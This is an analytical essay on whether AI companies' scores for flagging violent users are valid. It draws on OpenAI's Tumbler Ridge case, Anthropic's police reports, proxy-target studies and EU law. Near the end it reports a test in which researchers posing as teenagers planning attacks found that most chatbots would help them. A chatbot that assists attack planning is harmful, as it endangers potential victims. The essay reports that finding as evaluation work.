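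Developers often count only arrests for violent crimes, hoping that these are less affected by police discretion. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of violent incidents in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. Because the records include incidents that led to no arrest, they could compare how often Black and White offenders were arrested for reported crimes.

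The size and direction of the racial gap depended on the circumstances of the crime, so a developer could not correct for it with a single adjustment. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence. If police in one town arrest 60% of violent offenders and police in another arrest 30%, a model trained on arrests will rate equally violent people in the first town as twice as dangerous. Even these data leave out unreported crimes.

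Checking predictions against later arrests can't reveal this fault, because the model will predict new arrests correctly in both towns. The hospital algorithm that used costs as a proxy for health needs had the same problem. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same costs, so checking scores against costs would have revealed nothing wrong.

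Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral to the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

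The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced this measure of bias by 84%. This large improvement from changing the target suggests that the original target had caused most of the problem. A company that knows only who it banned can't check its score against a second record, as the researchers could with patients' health.

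### When acting on a score changes what happens

Even if every violent act were recorded, the follow-up data would have gaps, because people act on the scores. When a company bans a user, it stops seeing his conversations, and it may never learn of a later attack unless it can match a name in the news to an old account. Monahan described the same obstacle in 1981, writing in effect that nobody would know how often people committed as dangerous would otherwise have been violent unless someone was willing to leave some of them uncommitted.

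Help that prevents high-scoring people from attacking anyone can make a good score look useless. If 50 of the company's 1,000 highest-scoring users would attack someone, and outreach to their families stops 45 of them, a follow-up will find five attackers. If five of every 1,000 low-scoring users also attack someone, the two groups will look equally dangerous, although the high-scoring group had ten times the risk before the outreach. Retraining the model on these outcomes would push it to rate such users as safe.

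Surveillance can have the opposite effect, making a worthless score look predictive. If 5% of both high and low scorers break the law, but police watch the high scorers and detect 80% of their offences and 40% of the low scorers', the records will show offending rates of 4% and 2%. High scorers will appear twice as likely to offend.

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a prediction as part of an intervention and study the decisions and outcomes that follow, as well as its accuracy. Randomised trials can do this. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the programme works, but the advice might have helped students whatever their scores. To find out whether the scores added anything, researchers would also have to offer the same advice to students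 chosen without them.

A chatbot company could run such a trial with mild measures, such as showing a helpline number to a random half of the users just below its usual threshold. It couldn't decently do nothing about a random half of the users who have named a victim and a date. For those cases it has to look for situations where chance or history has already withheld the action:

- **Old conversations.** The company can score chats from before it acted on any scores, then check court records for what the users did afterwards. It must give the model only what was known at the time.
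- **Backlogs.** If reviewers fell behind for a month, some flagged users received no response. They are a fair comparison for users flagged in other months only if the reviewers weren't picking out the worst cases first.
- **Strict and lenient reviewers.** When software assigns cases at random, some users get a reviewer who bans often and others get one who rarely does. Differences in what the two groups later do can show the effect of a ban.
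- **Users near the threshold.** Someone who scores 0.79 is probably much like someone who scores 0.81. If only the second receives a warning, comparing many such pairs can show what warnings do, though only for users with scores in that range.

Rare outcomes make all of these difficult. In the company's 10 million accounts, the classifier missed ten violent users, and a random sample of 100,000 unflagged accounts would probably contain none of them. The company would do better to start with users known to have attacked someone and compare their earlier scores with those of similar users from the same months. This can give a rough catch rate and false alarm rate, but the share of correct flags in the comparison doesn't show how often flags are correct in practice until the company adjusts it for the real base rate, as Cansel's study illustrates. The company also knows only about attackers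 who were caught and linked to an account, and the rest may write differently.

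## What is known about user-risk classification at AI companies

AI companies have not published follow-up studies of the users they flag as dangerous. Outsiders know about these systems mainly from policy documents, a few aggregate figures, and cases that became public through a killing, an arrest or a police report. The cases show that companies may ask reviewers to judge whether a user broke the company's rules, whether they have already written a threat, or whether they will commit violence, which no transcript can settle.

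### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 its 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the government of British Columbia, over its failure to warn the police, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026).

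OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, which led to the ban, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

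Under that requirement, reviewers didn't have to estimate whether the user would ever attack anyone. The attack came about eight months later, so they may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. But someone can be months away from an attack and still be dangerous. In Douglas and Skeem's terms, the reviewers assessed the user's risk state once, and the ban then removed the account they would have needed to assess it again.

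The ban also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave that account to the police. A researcher who followed up only the banned account would have seen no activity after June 2025 and might have concluded that the ban had worked.

### How the new criteria changed the question

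O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI publicly described the revised policy in April 2026. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and accepts that this risk may exist even if the user hasn't explicitly discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

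This lowers the threshold for a referral, but it also changes the construct from planning to risk. Planning is something a user does, and a reviewer can look for signs of it in the text, whereas risk is the chance that something will happen later. Suppose the fictitious company used to count how many of three details (target, means and timing) a user had stated, and referred only users who had stated all three. The table compares that rule with two possible replacements.

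| Invented account | Details stated | Refer if all three | Refer if at least two | Refer if reviewers see a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a colleague, a knife and Friday | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names a former partner and a gun, but no date | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes for months about admiring school attackers and having nothing to lose | 0 | No | No | Probably |
| Asks for months about school attackers for a criminology thesis | 0 | No | No | Probably not |

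Requiring two details instead of three lowers the threshold, but no threshold on this scale can separate the admirer from the criminology student, because both score 0. A threshold low enough to refer the admirer would also refer the student and every user who has never mentioned violence. To distinguish the admirer from the student, reviewers need a different scale, based on signs such as admiration or hopelessness, and some evidence that those signs precede violence.

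A good argument for the revision is that people can plan an attack without telling a chatbot the target, method or timing. The old rule could miss these people, a fault Messick called construct underrepresentation. The new rule is more prone to the other fault he described, construct-irrelevant variance, because a gloomy style or an interest in past killings could affect the verdict. OpenAI uses "structured criteria" to assess the overall level of risk in serious cases, which may limit this problem, but its April document doesn't list the criteria or specify how many of the three details can be missing.

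The revision also affects anyone who trains or tests a model on these decisions. A referral under the old criteria meant that reviewers had found a plan, while one under the new criteria may mean only that they saw a risk. A model trained on both kinds of referral would learn a mixture of the two. The new definition could also increase referrals even if users were no more dangerous. A user who objects that he never named a victim now has a weaker defence, because the policy no longer requires a named victim.

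O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. This is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because referring every banned account would also have caught it. OpenAI could compare the old and new criteria by applying both to all the accounts it banned for violence that June and counting how many more people it would have referred under the new ones.

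### Over 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt "violent plots". Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate how often OpenAI refers users or how many of the referred users are harmless.

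If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it had in October 2025, 200 referrals would be about one per 4 million users. Readers can't tell from that total whether OpenAI is reporting only the clearest cases or missing most of the serious ones.

OpenAI does publish exact totals on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The emergency figure doesn't count referrals, which OpenAI starts itself.

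To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

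If those dates are right, his detention began around June 20. OpenAI must have referred him before then, so he can't be one of the 200 or more people referred between July and September. His detention shows that the authorities took his alleged messages seriously, but not that he would have attacked anyone. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators judged the man's messages without seeing ChatGPT's answers, which might show, for example, whether he or ChatGPT raised the subject of killing.

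The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking cases concern past conduct towards a victim, so even a conviction would be little evidence that OpenAI can forecast violence.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't listed the figures it will publish. Examples alone wouldn't help much, because the company will choose them.

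The same announcement introduced another construct, fixation on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of it, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI will need to define fixation well enough to separate it from a novelist's long project. Another new rule avoids this difficulty by limiting detail about past mass attacks regardless of "a user's age or reason for asking". That rule can't misjudge a user's intent because it doesn't depend on intent, but it limits the detail for everyone, including criminology students.

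### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic reported threats against its own staff and offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). The article draws on police records reviewed by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Five of the cases involved messages to Claude or customer support. In all five, Anthropic gave police information identifying the user, even when its own security staff doubted the threat was credible.

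| Month | What the user reportedly wrote | What Anthropic's employee told police | What the user later told reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | He would come to the office with his pistol | He believed the threat was credible | Anthropic was right to report him |
| July | A bomb would reach the headquarters that afternoon | He did not consider the threat credible | Declined to answer questions |
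| August | He had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | He was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record | He had been joking |

Anthropic reported these users whether or not its employee found the threat credible, so a referral meant only that someone had written a threat, not that Anthropic expected an attack. The rule is defensible and much easier to apply than a forecast. But it would be a mistake to use these referrals later as examples of dangerous users when training a model.

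The timing also suggests that Anthropic was partly documenting threats. It reported the July bomb threat the day after the supposed attack. In August, it contacted the police on a Tuesday morning about a message from the previous Friday afternoon, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). Such reports may help prevent a later attack, but they would have come too late to stop one on the day.

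In the June case, the employee had checked the user's background and found a criminal history involving violence, which a classifier that read only the chat would not have had. The employee also noted that the user was in Oklahoma, where Anthropic has no office. The user had been trying to get a refund, and said he still uses Claude. The August user, who said he was joking, lost his account but had not been arrested or charged as of early September. So a ban isn't a reliable sign of which threats Anthropic's staff took most seriously.

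According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that her messages were severe enough to be sent to human reviewers, who alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary", according to a report by the local station WINK News cited in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

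She is charged under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony. The charge is an allegation about what she wrote, and a court could convict her without finding that she was going to attack the sheriff's office.

A user might explain that what they typed was a joke or a diary entry. That could be true, but a guilty person might say the same thing. The transcript is unlikely to show which is the case, whereas police can check whether the user really bought a gun.

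Anthropic also told the FBI about a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). That makes it less likely that he was about to attack, but it doesn't mean Anthropic was wrong to think he had written a threat.

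### What the published policies cover

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 10, allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Because the test is sincere belief, staff could meet it while relying on an invalid risk score. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies don't state who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

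*AI Accomplices?*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about their approach to violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it in November 2026. A study of published policies can show whether a company has told users its threshold, but not how consistently reviewers apply it or how many of the people they report are harmless.

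Companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas such as fraud and surveillance. The case studies show what misuse looks like, but they cover only operations Anthropic found, so they provide no estimate of how many it missed.

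### Why an attack or an arrest doesn't validate a score

The Tumbler Ridge case is too little evidence to show whether OpenAI can recognise dangerous users. OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account months before the attack, but the company's reviewers didn't refer the account. Software that flagged accounts at random would occasionally flag a future killer, and an excellent system would sometimes miss one.

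Suppose two companies each have 20 users who later attack someone. One company refers 18 of them to the police beforehand and the other refers two. If journalists uncover one unreferred attacker at each company, the public will know the same about both, although one referred nine times as many attackers. To compare the companies, the public would need to know how many attackers each referred and how many harmless users each referred, since a company could catch all 20 attackers by referring every user.

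An arrest after a referral is weak evidence that the referral was correct, because the reviewer, the officer who makes the arrest and the prosecutor who files the charge have all read the same messages. All three may make the same mistake, just as several reviewers of the same transcript may.

Police can provide better evidence if they find something outside the chat, such as a map of the target or a list of names. Even finding a gun has to be weighed against how many harmless Americans own one. A visit that turns up nothing may still have prevented an attack.

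Court results can help validate a narrower score. If the company claims only to detect written threats, convictions for making threats are relevant because a court has examined the words and their context, but those convictions wouldn't show how many threats the company missed.

### Whether companies should report sooner

The case for earlier referral is that a company's reviewers have only a transcript, while the police may be able to find out whether the user owns guns, has threatened other people or has worried the neighbours. A weak sign in a chat could become a strong one when officers combine it with those facts. If a company waits until the transcript alone reveals an imminent attack, nobody may make that connection in time. Banning the user is a poor substitute because a banned user can open another account, as the attacker did. A needless police visit is unpleasant, but it does much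 less harm than an attack like this one, which killed eight people.

But a looser rule would probably report many harmless people for each attacker, because serious violence is so rare. Some of them would face more than an unpleasant visit from the police. The Brazilian farmer, whose guilt is still in dispute, spent 54 days in custody. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but a successful appeal can't undo a police raid. People with violent thoughts might also stop sharing them with a chatbot, which could then no longer calm them down or direct them to help. If a company reports people for what they may do, governments could also press it to report other plans, such as a protest.

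These arguments conflict more over forecasts than over written threats. If a user names a target and claims to have a new gun, the company can quote those words to the police, and the user can explain or dispute them. The disagreement is harder to resolve for accounts like the one OpenAI banned in June 2025, where reviewers found no imminent plan. Much then depends on how many harmless people a company would report for each attacker. Many people would probably accept earlier referral if the number were ten, but if it were 10,000, the police could hardly investigate them all, and many innocent people would come under suspicion. OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals doesn't help determine which number is closer to the truth.

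### The missing figures

Outsiders would need the following information to judge whether a company's user-risk scores are valid. A company could publish it without identifying users or revealing which phrases trigger a flag.

1. The definition of each target, and the date of every change to it.
2. The number of active accounts, and how many of them the company flagged, reviewed, banned and referred in the same period.
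3. The number of referrals for written threats and the number for forecasts of violence, counted separately.
4. How often independent reviewers agree about a user's risk, corrected for chance. OpenAI's published figures on agreement among clinicians concern ChatGPT's replies.
5. The number of written threats that reviewers find in a random sample of unflagged conversations.
6. What happened after each referral within a fixed period, including cases where police found nothing or did not investigate.
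7. How many known attackers had used the product, and how many of those the company had flagged or referred beforehand. The same figures for similar users who attacked nobody would provide a comparison.
8. False alarm rates by language, dialect and age, and for people such as novelists and survivors of violence.
9. The number of appeals, the share that succeed, and the usual delay between a message and a referral.
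10. The results of tests with planted conversations.

beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reports that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as teenagers planning attacks and found that eight of ten chatbots would typically help them. A similar test of a company's monitoring could measure how many staged threats it detects, but not how well the company predicts violence.

Companies could compile most of these figures from their own records. They would need the police to tell them what happened after a referral, and some forces may refuse. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the country's police so that referrals reach them quickly. The police could use the same contacts to tell OpenAI which referrals were false alarms.

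## How developers choose, revise and abandon targets

Any figure a company publishes about its classifier depends on the target its developers chose. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they make that choice. Each spent about an hour describing a past project and then working through an invented one, such as predicting which students are "academically at-risk".

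### What data scientists weigh

The data scientists weighed five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the time and data required, and portability (how easily other schools or hospitals could use the same target). They often relaxed their standards for validity but were stricter about prediction. One used a score of .7, on the index where .5 is chance, as the cutoff for continuing a project. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists are stricter about prediction because one number can summarise it, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

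When a target was hard to predict, some developers swapped it for another. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with a heart condition, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. Both are real complications, but the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new target's definition, so it may have done better partly because its inputs nearly contained the answer. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

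The fictitious company could make a worse swap. Suppose its model scores .62 at predicting assaults in court records and .93 at predicting next month's bans. If the company requires a score of at least .7, it would choose bans, which are easier to predict because reviewers impose them after reading the same messages as the model. Developers who insist on a minimum predictive score but are flexible about validity will tend, after repeated swaps, to end up with targets that their own organisation produces.

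Colleagues can also push developers towards a less valid target. One data scientist combined several outcomes to measure students' "engagement", but engineers and product managers distrusted the result when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The data scientist went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data".

Revising a target can also improve it. A data scientist in veterinary medicine defined animal diseases by going through records with a vet, finding misclassified animals and changing the rules, and repeated this process 20 to 30 times. Another data scientist abandoned a model for coeliac disease even though it predicted test results well. Doctors had ordered the tests only for patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everybody, and the accuracy figures did not reflect this difference.

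For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, rather than commit to a target before they see any data. A team can then change its target but can't quietly lower its standard for validity. The company could require, for example, that any new target come from a source other than its own reviewers.

Fifteen interviews can show that these practices exist and how people justify them, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, a practice reported by one person in fifteen could be used by anywhere from 0.2% to 32% of the profession. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own professional networks. They also interviewed nobody who builds user-risk classifiers, and the interviewees described their own work from memory.

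### An audit of published measures

Published research often has similar gaps. Li and colleagues, who proposed the "Validity Card", graded 17 influential language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of qualities such as hate, solidarity and political ideology. To get a "yes" for its definition, a paper had to draw on existing theory and define the construct independently of its dataset. A paper that defined toxicity as whatever a particular toxicity detector flags would get a "partial".

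| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Review of the measure's content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Handling of confounding factors | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Most of the papers defined their construct properly, but none fully ruled out that its score measured something else, such as topic or length. A paper that measured how teachers build on what students say received the only "yes" for convergent validity and the only "yes" for prediction.

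The 17 papers aren't a random sample, and some of the standards were very high. For example, a paper had to use formal methods of causal inference to get a "yes" for confounding. Li and colleagues suggest that future audits use two independent graders, but they don't report how well graders agreed in their own audit, so it lacks the kind of reliability evidence that 11 of the papers provided.

They also tried two of their own checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. Features meant to capture a comment's topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, which they treat as a warning sign. But they calculated those features from the comment's words, and people usually express gratitude with words such as "thanks". They may therefore have mistaken signs of gratitude for effects of topic. A company that tested its score for stated threats against a list of violent words could make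 the same mistake.

### The case against predicting individuals

A clear definition doesn't settle whether anyone should use the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 documents and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and life insurance. They looked for seven faults:

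1. A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. Tutoring won't keep a student who is leaving because of a move to another city.
2. The target may not match the construct.
3. The people scored may differ from those in the training data. In some places that use one American pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so courts detain too many people.
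4. Many social outcomes are hard to predict, partly because people commit some crimes on the spur of the moment.
5. If two groups have different base rates, a score that means the same risk in both can't also give them equal false alarm rates.
6. Giving people a real chance to challenge decisions uses up much of the labour that automation saves.
7. People adapt. COMPAS asks defendants whether some people must be "beaten up" to send a message, and a defendant can easily work out which answer is safer.

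Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every fault in every system. They argue that the faults come from the ordinary steps of building such a model, so new systems will probably have them too. They would therefore treat these systems as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them, whereas critics now have to show repeatedly that a system does harm.

The evidence is uneven. For the life insurance tool, it is partial or circumstantial for all seven faults. The eight cases were also chosen for their importance and for having enough documentation, so they can't show that every such system fails.

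Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by arguing that some decisions need only a forecast, such as whether to take an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no such case among the systems they examined. Banning a user also differs from carrying an umbrella, because the ban may change what the user does next.

Another reply is that the alternatives may be worse. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang point out that officials who write simple eligibility rules often leave the goals vague and never test whether the rules work. Human judgement also has a long record of failure. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) returns to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, and argues that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition" when there are few possible outcomes and a machine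 can read the data. A rule built to minimise errors on a recorded outcome has an advantage when people count those errors, but this doesn't help if the outcome is the wrong one. The paper also warns that such tools can erode expertise and take over decisions that should be left to people's discretion.

Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm. The alternatives they suggest are simpler rules, lotteries among qualified applicants, and increasing the supply of a scarce resource. None of these would help a company decide which threats to report, but their demand that developers justify the system still seems reasonable, because only the company has the records needed to test its score. All four authors have since joined Liu and colleagues in arguing that researchers should evaluate a prediction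 together with the action it leads to, which would still allow systems that pass such a test.

Their definition excludes models that imitate past human judgements, so it doesn't cover the fictitious company's score, which is trained on reviewers' verdicts. Oddly, if the company improved its label by training on later assaults instead, the score would become the kind of system they oppose.

### Products that companies withdrew

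HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in 2020. The company said its analysis of language had improved and visual analysis no longer added much. A privacy group had also complained about the product to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

HireVue removed video from its software's inputs but kept the same prediction target. According to Wang and colleagues, the software is supposed to measure job performance and predicts success after joining a firm. Its models learn from people whom employers have already hired, so even without video, the training data include no outcomes for rejected applicants.

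In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotions, and gave existing customers until June 2023 to stop using the feature. Its reasons included the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy. The first two concern validity, and better training data wouldn't settle the disagreement about what emotions are. Microsoft planned to keep the technology for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A blind user may find a guess about a friend's expression helpful, but that doesn't make it more valid than the same guess in a job interview.

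Other developers abandoned a product or plan for different reasons. Wang and colleagues describe how Epic, a healthcare software company, claimed an area under the curve (AUC) of .76 to .83 for its sepsis warning system, but a 2021 study measured .63. After press coverage, Epic stopped selling the standard version. Transplant officials rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained, partly because it would have given patients whose kidneys failed young a better chance of a transplant. Even with perfectly accurate predictions, the plan would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health.

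### What European law bans

The EU's AI Act bans some targets in particular settings. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. Two of them, recognizing emotions in workplaces and schools and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, have been illegal since February 2025.

The EU AI Act's ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess or predict a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts tools that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour", so even an accurate system could be illegal.

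The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the word "solely" makes this ban narrow. The ban can apply to private companies in some cases. It might cover the violence-risk score, depending on what the score uses and what the company does with it. A score based on a user's age, sex and hours of activity would be much closer to what the ban covers than a report that quotes a threat.

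The emotion ban has an exception for medical and safety uses, and the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer therefore can't use a camera to infer that an employee is angry, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring anger from the wording of an email. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions as well as emotions. Another recital raises doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply equally outside work and school, where the Act allows the technology but classes it as high-risk.

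According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a system must meet every condition of a ban to be illegal, and most systems that fall under an exception count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July delayed the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments left both bans in force, and the Commission said that wider enforcement, including of prohibited practices, would begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A shop that reads its customers' emotions from camera images is outside the ban and doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

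### Five remedies for a failed target

Suppose the fictitious company finds that its violence-risk score mostly measures angry language. It has five main options, some of which it can combine.

| Remedy | The company's version | Does it make the score more valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an observable act | Detect stated threats against a particular person | Yes, as a measure of threats |
| Narrow the harm and the period | Forecast a physical attack within 30 days | Only if the data can support the forecast |
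| Report the evidence | Send reviewers the messages without a score | No, it removes the score from the report |
| Limit what the score may trigger | Use it only to decide which accounts to read first | No |
| Drop the target | Stop scoring violence risk | No score remains |

A stated threat is easier to check and dispute than a forecast, but a company that detects only stated threats would miss people who plan violence without announcing it. OpenAI wanted to reach those people when it revised its referral criteria.

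A 30-day forecast is clearer than one with no time limit, but it leaves the company with much less data. If 100 of its 10 million users commit serious violence in a year, about eight will do so in an average 30-day period. If a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags will be correct, compared with almost one in 100 for a full-year forecast. The company would also need years to collect enough cases for a test, and the forecast would not cover an attack eight months away.

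If the company reports evidence instead of a verdict, a reviewer or police officer sees what the user wrote, the surrounding conversation and the chatbot's replies, with no number to mistake for a finding about the person. The classifier flags roughly 10,000 accounts a year. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take about 3,400 hours, and a large company could hire enough staff to do that. A bigger problem is that judgements would be less consistent, because each reader has to rely on intuition, and a lurid passage can easily outweigh the fact that most people who write such things are harmless. The company should therefore include what it knows about how often similar reports lead to nothing. A model would still select which accounts people read, and that selection could still rely on the old construct.

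The quickest remedy is to use the score only to order the review queue, which reduces the harm from false alarms because nobody is banned on the score alone. But if reviewers have time for 2,000 of the 10,000 accounts, the order determines which 8,000 nobody reads, and one of those may contain a calm message about a former wife's daily movements. The company could reserve part of the reviewers' time for randomly chosen accounts, which would also show what the score misses. It would have to enforce the limit on the score's use, because a manager under pressure after an attack may want to use it for bans.

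Dropping the target makes sense if the score adds no information beyond how angry a user's language is and no better label is available. The company could still act on reports from other users and enforce its rules against threats. It would lose any chance of noticing a dangerous pattern that no rule covers, but a score that measures only anger was unlikely to reveal one. It should also delete the old scores, because reviewers who can still look up a user's score of 0.93 may keep relying on it.
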